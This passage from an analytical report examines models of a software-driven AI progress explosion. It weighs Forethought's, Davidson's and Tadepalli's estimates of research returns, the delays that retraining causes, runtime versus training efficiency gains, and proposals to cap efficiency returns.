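| At least 10 years | 19% | 17% |

A delay makes rapid progress slightly more likely in these simulations. As software approaches its ceiling, r falls and progress slows, so a developer can return to longer training runs. This softens the slowdown, just as shorter runs dampened the acceleration. However, the differences are too small to take seriously. Forethought's main results, which also leave out retraining, give 57 and 18 per cent, so a difference of a point or so could come from random sampling.

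### A sudden start with long training runs

The $N+1$ rule assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of the opposite case, in which full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days. The first fully capable system takes $10^{29}$ FLOP to train. The developer then splits that computing capacity equally between research and further training.

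The model improves much more slowly than the methods used to train it. After 60 days, training methods are four times as efficient, but the system's total effective training compute has risen only 1.6-fold, because most of it still comes from the original run. The increase is 2.5-fold after 100 days and 13-fold after 200. (Davidson's text gives 100-fold for day 200, which does not match his own table.)

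A second spreadsheet applies every improvement immediately. Davidson thinks this suits better prompting, better tool use, quantisation and perhaps fine-tuning. The table shows the time until software becomes infinite in each version.

| $N$ | First doubling of software, with AI labour held fixed | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
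| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | not given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or gains that need no retraining are large. If runs have shrunk to a month or less, he considers a faster explosion much more plausible.

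The spreadsheet's assumptions are more favorable to the developer than the paper's title suggests. It adds new training to the existing system, so none of the original training is lost and each day's training uses the latest methods. A developer who had to start from scratch would lose the earlier work and might be unable to adopt a new architecture halfway through. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version with retraining from scratch, but doesn't report its results.

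However, a 100-day run would be too long at the speeds the spreadsheet assumes. If training efficiency doubles every 35 days, the $1/g$ rule gives a best length of about 50 days. The longest delays therefore matter most in the first few months after an unexpected jump, before the developer has had time to switch to shorter runs.

### Whether runtime gains would come first

Davidson's analysis of retraining excludes runtime efficiency and other improvements made after training, which he says could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. The speed of takeoff depends on whether runtime gains can sustain an acceleration while the developer waits for a better model.

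This simulation keeps the earlier example's runtime returns of 0.6, training returns of 0.4, θ of 2 and lack of a parallel-work penalty. Runtime gains now take effect immediately, but each new model takes 90 days to train and uses the methods available when its training began. Cumulative research doubles in the first 30 days. The last two columns show the proportional growth rate of cumulative research, relative to day 0, just before and just after the developer installs a new model.

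| Day | Number of researchers | Effective training compute of the newest model | Growth rate before installation | Growth rate after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | – | 1.00 |
| 90 | 2.7x | 1x | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 180 | 5.0x | 2.0x | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| 270 | 17x | 2.9x | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| 360 | 57x | 6.6x | 0.58 | 2.95 |

The model that finishes on day 90 brings no improvement, because its training began on day 0 with the old methods. For the first six months, the developer gets more researchers but not better ones, and growth falls to a third of its initial rate. An outsider could easily conclude that the feedback loop had failed. Then a better model arrives and growth immediately nearly quadruples. Each later model also speeds up growth, which then slows until the next one arrives. If training runs have a fixed length, software never becomes infinite in finite time, as Ord's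 argument about generation times implies, but it eventually outgrows any exponential.

If runtime returns were above 1, the first phase would accelerate without a new model. The available estimates don't show whether returns are above 1 for gains that take effect immediately. Forethought's estimate for runtime efficiency alone starts from gains in training efficiency and converts them into models that need less compute to run, which the developer would still have to train. The price data don't isolate immediate gains either, since part of the fall in running costs came from new, smaller models.

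Even so, the price data allow a rough estimate. At the corrected rate of 3.2x a year, runtime gains would increase the number of researchers by about a third during a three-month training run. If automation made those gains arrive ten times as fast, the increase would be about 18-fold. Both figures probably overstate the effect of gains that need no training.

It is also unclear whether AI agents would find runtime gains first. These gains often take few resources to test, but OpenAI reports lower success rates for agents writing code for running models (25 per cent) than for agents launching training runs (35 per cent). Launching a run is a different job from inventing a better training method, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of research agents will master first. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two agents in METR's test on NanoGPT training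 improved training speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. However, the project's maintainer praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5, and that kind of work is closer to the engineering that makes models cheaper to run.

#### What would end the runtime phase

A phase based on runtime gains could end because the immediate gains run out. For example, if a model stores each parameter in 16 bits, developers can halve the storage only four times before they reach a single bit, and quality would probably suffer well before then. Even if running the AI took less and less compute, progress could also stall because the AI cannot do some essential tasks, as in Tadepalli's model, or because compute for experiments is scarce.

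The developer could also end the phase by using runtime gains to get a better model sooner. Once fewer chips can run the same number of AI researchers, the developer can use the remaining chips for the next training run. Runtime gains also speed up reinforcement learning directly, because much of that training consists of letting the model attempt problems. The wait for better researchers might therefore be shorter than the length of current training runs suggests.

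Only some of the earlier runtime gains carry over to the new model. General improvements to serving code may still work, but the developer has to repeat quantisation and distillation for the new model, and a new architecture may need different code altogether. If new models arrive every few weeks, each may be obsolete before engineers have made it as efficient to run as they could.

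## Calibrated estimates: whether each kind of gain clears the threshold

Retraining changes how quickly the loop speeds up, but whether it speeds up at all depends on the returns to research. Forethought and Tadepalli both estimate these returns for a fixed stock of chips. Forethought estimates them for all software and, more roughly, for runtime efficiency alone. Tadepalli estimates them separately for efficiency and for the automated task share. The outcome depends on two of these estimates, 1.2 and 1.07, which are so close to the threshold of 1 that changing a single assumption can move either below it.

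### One figure for all software

Forethought starts with returns of 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision, the field it thinks has the best data. It then makes five adjustments to estimate returns for automated researchers with no new chips. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculation for runtime efficiency alone. The last three entries in that column are this report's own arithmetic.

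| Step | All software | Runtime efficiency only |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Conversion into copies | 2.8 | about 1 |
| Gains made after pretraining | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

In the middle column, the conversion uses a θ of 2, and the next step adds 45 per cent for fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. The remaining steps lower the figure. Once compute stops growing, researchers can no longer run more experiments of a given size each year than the year before. Forethought lowers the figure only modestly for this, because it thinks the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and extra compute has not let laboratories run more of those.

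The next reduction removes easy gains that appeared only because growing hardware let researchers look for methods nobody could try before. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for vision includes such gains, while OpenAI's 16-month figure holds performance fixed and should exclude them, so Forethought multiplies by 9/16. Finally, returns should get worse as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. Forethought puts that limit about ten orders of magnitude away, expects software to cover three of them by 2030, and lowers the estimate by three-tenths.

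The upward adjustments roughly triple the estimate and the downward ones cut it by more than two-thirds. The result is close to the original 1.4 only because they nearly cancel, and most of them are judgement calls. Forethought gives no data for the 45 per cent increase, for example, and without it the final figure would be 0.83. The 9/16 factor looks too severe, because OpenAI compared later methods on smaller and smaller training runs, whereas a developer with a fixed stock of chips can keep using all of them. Without that factor, the final figure would be 2.1.

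The distance to the limit is mostly guesswork. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research takes $10^{28}$ FLOP to train, compared with about $10^{24}$ for a human lifetime of learning. This suggests that training could become 10,000 times more efficient before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Forethought then adds four to ten factors of ten for ways to improve on human learning, such as better data and much more of it. Allowing for uncertainty in both parts, it puts the limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away. The last step in the table would give 0.85 if the limit were 6 factors of ten away, and about 1.4 if it were 16.

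In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one of Forethought's authors accepted that the simulations should use a much wider range for this limit and give more weight to very dramatic explosions. By contrast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

### What the 60 per cent measures

Forethought's simulations draw r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which is a third of its central estimate of 1.2 to three times that estimate. About 58 per cent of the draws are therefore above 1, which gives its "~60%" chance of acceleration. The width of the range hardly changes this share. It would be 63 per cent if the range ran from half the central estimate to twice it, and 54 per cent if it ran from a tenth to ten times.

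The headline result is a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into one. Its similarity to the earlier number is a coincidence. Forethought credits software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. In the simulations, full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. In 60 per cent of draws the initial speed-up is at least sixfold, so software can reach the three-year mark without accelerating further.

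The right-hand column shows what would happen if software kept its initial speed and had no ceiling:

| Progress compressed | Forethought's simulations | Constant speed after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more into one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more into one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more into four months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years or more into four months | about 10% | 0% |

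Over a full year, the draws that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or approach the ceiling. The headline result therefore depends mainly on how much automation speeds up research at the start, and is weak evidence about whether r is above 1. The feedback loop matters much more for short bursts.

Forethought also ran a version that starts before full automation, with the speed-up growing over five years. It raised the central r to 1.7 because the run-up to full automation happens inside the simulation, and it also moved the ceiling further away. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one rose only from 56 to 59 per cent, but the chance of compressing ten years into one rose from 17 to 32 per cent. Higher returns and a more distant ceiling seem to make the largest explosions more likely without much changing the chance of moderate ones.

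### Runtime efficiency without the conversion

Forethought estimated runtime efficiency separately to check whether its main result depends on assigning a value to quality. It lowers the estimate of 1.4 to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency should cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and better caching, and concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

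This calculation stops after the third row of the table. The main estimate's last three reductions account for fixed chips and a limit to software, both of which also apply to runtime efficiency. Applying these reductions leaves 0.3 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

That may be too harsh, because two of the reductions fit runtime research poorly. Forethought says that experiments are much less of a bottleneck for gains made after pretraining. Also, unlike some training methods, quantisation and caching don't depend on ever-larger training runs. If we apply only the last reduction to gains made after pretraining, and all three to the converted training gains, the range becomes 0.3 to 1.0.

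OpenAI's image-recognition study is a more direct check because it found that runtime efficiency doubled every 15 months. The figures for computer vision imply that the number of researchers doubled about every 12.6 months, so the returns were 0.84 (12.6/15). This estimate needs no reduction for hardware scale because the study held performance fixed. The other two reductions lower it to 0.44, which rises to about 0.9 if gains made after pretraining double it.

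Forethought also lists Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software, where researchers measured runtime efficiency directly. The returns were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for logic solvers and 3.5 for general problem solvers. These estimates at least show that returns above 1 occur. But computers improved while people were writing this software, so these returns, too, might have been lower on fixed hardware.

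Runtime returns below 1 don't rule out an explosion, because training gains contribute as well. In the table's middle column, training gains used to build better models contribute 0.83 after all three reductions, and the 45 per cent for later improvements adds 0.37, for a total of 1.2. That total excludes techniques that reduce only the compute needed to run a model, which would add at most 0.3, or at most 0.7 if two of the reductions don't apply to them. The total under the additive condition is therefore between 1.2 and 1.9, although neither training gains nor runtime gains would clearly be enough alone.

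### Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency

Tadepalli avoids a long chain of adjustments by dividing one growth rate by another. Efficiency, in his sense of the work AI gets out of each unit of running compute on tasks it already does, has grown by 0.92 log points a year. (A log point is a unit of continuous growth, and 0.69 a year means doubling every year.) Research input has grown by 0.86, so

$$r_E=\frac{0.92}{0.86}=1.07$$

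with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, when sustaining the next doubling requires a factor of 2.

The figure for research input comes from staff growth at frontier laboratories since late 2022, about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, all of them covered in the sections on training efficiency and prices. This table gives the returns that each would imply by itself, with research input still growing by 0.86:

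| What the source measures | Weight | Log points a year | Implied returns | Range from the source's own interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.50 to 2.22 |
| Training compute for a fixed loss, language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.68 to 2.15 |
| Training compute for a fixed accuracy, ImageNet | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.39 to 2.42 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | not given |

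Three of the four estimates are above 1, but all three of their intervals include values below 1. With equal weights, the overall returns would be 0.92, so the baseline is above the threshold only because Tadepalli gives half the weight to the price estimate. Leaving out the fourth source would raise the overall returns to 1.26. The figure of 0.09 is probably too low for a developer with many chips. The gain of up to tenfold calculated earlier for such a developer over the six years after 2017 is 0.38 log points a year, which implies returns of about 0.45.

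#### Training data in a runtime estimate

Only the first source, the price estimate, measures running costs. Tadepalli acknowledges this, and includes the others because the price estimate uses a small set of open models over a short period. He is also somewhat reassured by how close the price and training rates are. But similar growth rates don't show that a training gain reduces running costs one for one. If the training gains saved data and parameters equally, running costs would fall at only half the training rate. The average would then be 0.75 log points and the returns 0.87.

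The bias could also go the other way, because a training gain spent on quality may be worth more than the same gain spent on copies. In his comparison of published estimates, he lists his 1.07 beside Forethought's 1.2, but the 1.2 also includes a value for new abilities. His 1.07 is more comparable to the estimate of 1 to 2 for runtime efficiency, before the last three reductions.

#### Mismatched periods

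The price estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, the training estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012, and the staff figures start in late 2022. Dividing the rate of efficiency gains over that decade by the recent growth rate of staff understates returns if research grew more slowly before the hiring boom. Ho and Whitfill's returns of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for vision are both higher than those in the table. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. With that growth as the denominator, the rate for language models would imply returns of almost 5.

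Even if the dates matched, the ratio would equal the returns only after research and efficiency had both grown steadily for a while. When hiring suddenly speeds up, progress takes a year or two to catch up, and until then the ratio understates the returns.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. The staff count leaves out research done by AI, so it understates the growth of research input if AI tools were already helping in 2024 and 2025. It also leaves out compute for experiments. Including that compute raises the growth of research input to 1.15, the upper end of Tadepalli's range, and lowers the returns by a quarter, to 0.80. Forethought makes the same reduction for the same reason. Tadepalli doesn't account for returns getting worse as software approaches its limit. Applying Forethought's 30% reduction for that would lower the estimate to about 0.56.

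### From task lengths to a share of tasks

Testing the capability condition requires knowing how fast the share of automated tasks is growing, and no public list records which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research and development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings. He instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

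He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also weights tasks by the hours they take, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. The share left to humans is then the share of all research hours that belongs to tasks longer than the horizon. If that share falls as a power of task length, then

$$1-\alpha \propto h^{-k}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $k$ says how quickly long tasks become rare. Tadepalli estimates $k$ at 1.31 from the times people took on METR's own tasks. Every doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to humans.

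Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing on fixed chips. With the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.61,

$$r_C=\frac{1.31\times 0.46\times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86}\approx 3.5$$

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs, and a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of cumulative research divides the human-only share by about 2.5. That raises the human-task ceiling about 11-fold, though not research itself.

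The weakest input is $k$, because it is estimated from only the 15 of 96 tasks in the sample that are longer than four hours. A two-hour cutoff gives a $k$ of 0.73 and a one-hour cutoff gives 0.52, which would lower the capability returns to 1.9 and 1.4. If task lengths followed one power law, the cutoff would not matter this much. Part of the problem is missing data on long tasks. The longest measured time is 18.5 hours, and METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks it estimates at eight hours or more, so long tasks may look rarer than they are. Research projects can last for months, so a longer horizon might automate much less of the remaining work than 60 per cent per doubling.

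METR also built these tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, to test AI systems. A five-hour task with a clear goal may be a poor stand-in for five hours of deciding what to investigate.

No one has estimated σ for AI research either. The 0.61 comes from a growth model by Epoch AI, and Tadepalli varies σ from 0 to 0.83. When σ is 0, the capability returns are 1.35, and they fall to 0.5 only if $k$ is also at its lowest value. More recent horizon data would raise the returns. Chan and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about three months since 2024, which would imply capability returns of around 5.

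### Both conditions in half of the draws

Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

In 56 per cent of draws the efficiency returns are above 1, and in 85 per cent the capability returns are. The median capability return is 2.0, below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for $k$ and σ extend much further below their baselines than above them.

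The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not a probability of an intelligence explosion. When the central estimate of the deciding return is near 1, about half of the draws will be above 1 however good the evidence is. The share also depends on the choice of sources. With running costs as the only source, the efficiency returns would be above 1 in about 74 per cent of draws. Drawing from each of the four sources in turn gives about 57 per cent with his weights, and about half with equal weights.

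The draws also vary only the inputs to a fixed model, which assumes that efficiency and capability cannot replace each other, that experiments need no compute, and that both elasticities stay constant. The inputs are drawn independently, although faster software progress would probably raise both efficiency and the time horizon. The two conditions may therefore hold together more often than the draws suggest. Chan and colleagues add the more general concern that economists have checked growth models of this kind mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, while AI research is already growing far faster.

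The order of the two returns is more certain, with efficiency returns lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws. The growth of research input doesn't affect this comparison, because both returns are divided by it. But the result does depend on $k$. When $k$ is 0.52, the baseline capability returns are 1.4, not far above the efficiency returns of 1.07.

Tadepalli also calculated how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The rest comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress leads to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

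This is a good reason to measure efficiency better, though the 45 per cent depends partly on the ranges. Efficiency matters most because its range extends both below and above the threshold, while most of the range for capability is well above it. If better data on long research tasks lowered $k$, capability would account for more of the uncertainty.

### Whether to slow efficiency first

Based on these results, Tadepalli suggests that regulators focus on efficiency. In his model, capping the efficiency returns at 1 is enough to rule out a lasting acceleration, and at the baseline this would lower them by only about 6 per cent. Regulators would have to lower the returns to capability by about 71 per cent to get the same result.

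The policy would be harder to carry out than the 6 per cent figure suggests. That figure applies only if the efficiency returns are exactly 1.07. In the draws where an explosion occurs, the returns are typically about 1.4, so a cap would have to lower them by more than a quarter. At the upper end of the interval, it would have to lower them by 60 per cent. Regulators could not tell how large a reduction they needed without the data that Tadepalli finds lacking.

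The inference also depends on the rule of the smaller return. Under the additive condition, using the earlier breakdown, techniques that improve only runtime efficiency contribute 0 to 0.7 of a total between 1.2 and 1.9. Blocking all of them would still leave 1.2, so progress would keep accelerating. Halving the contribution of training gains would reduce the total to between 0.8 and 1.5, which might be enough to stop the acceleration, so training would be the better target under this condition.

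The two models disagree less if the cap covers everything Tadepalli counts as efficiency, including many of the training gains. But the cap would then apply to much ordinary AI development, and regulators would have to decide whether each improvement made a model better at an old task or able to do a new one.

Limits on capability may be easier to define. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how far capabilities can increase within a given period. In Tadepalli's model, such a limit would not affect long-run acceleration unless it were very strict. It could still slow a temporary early burst of progress, which an efficiency cap might not prevent. It would also act directly on AI capabilities, the source of many of the risks Chan and colleagues describe.

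The proposed cap would also be difficult to enforce. It limits the returns to research, so efficiency could still double whenever cumulative research doubles. If automated researchers made research grow ten times as fast, efficiency could grow ten times as fast too. Regulators would need to track both efficiency and cumulative research inside each company, including research done by AI. A developer can install more efficient software on its own chips without releasing a product, so outsiders might not notice a breach until long after it happened.
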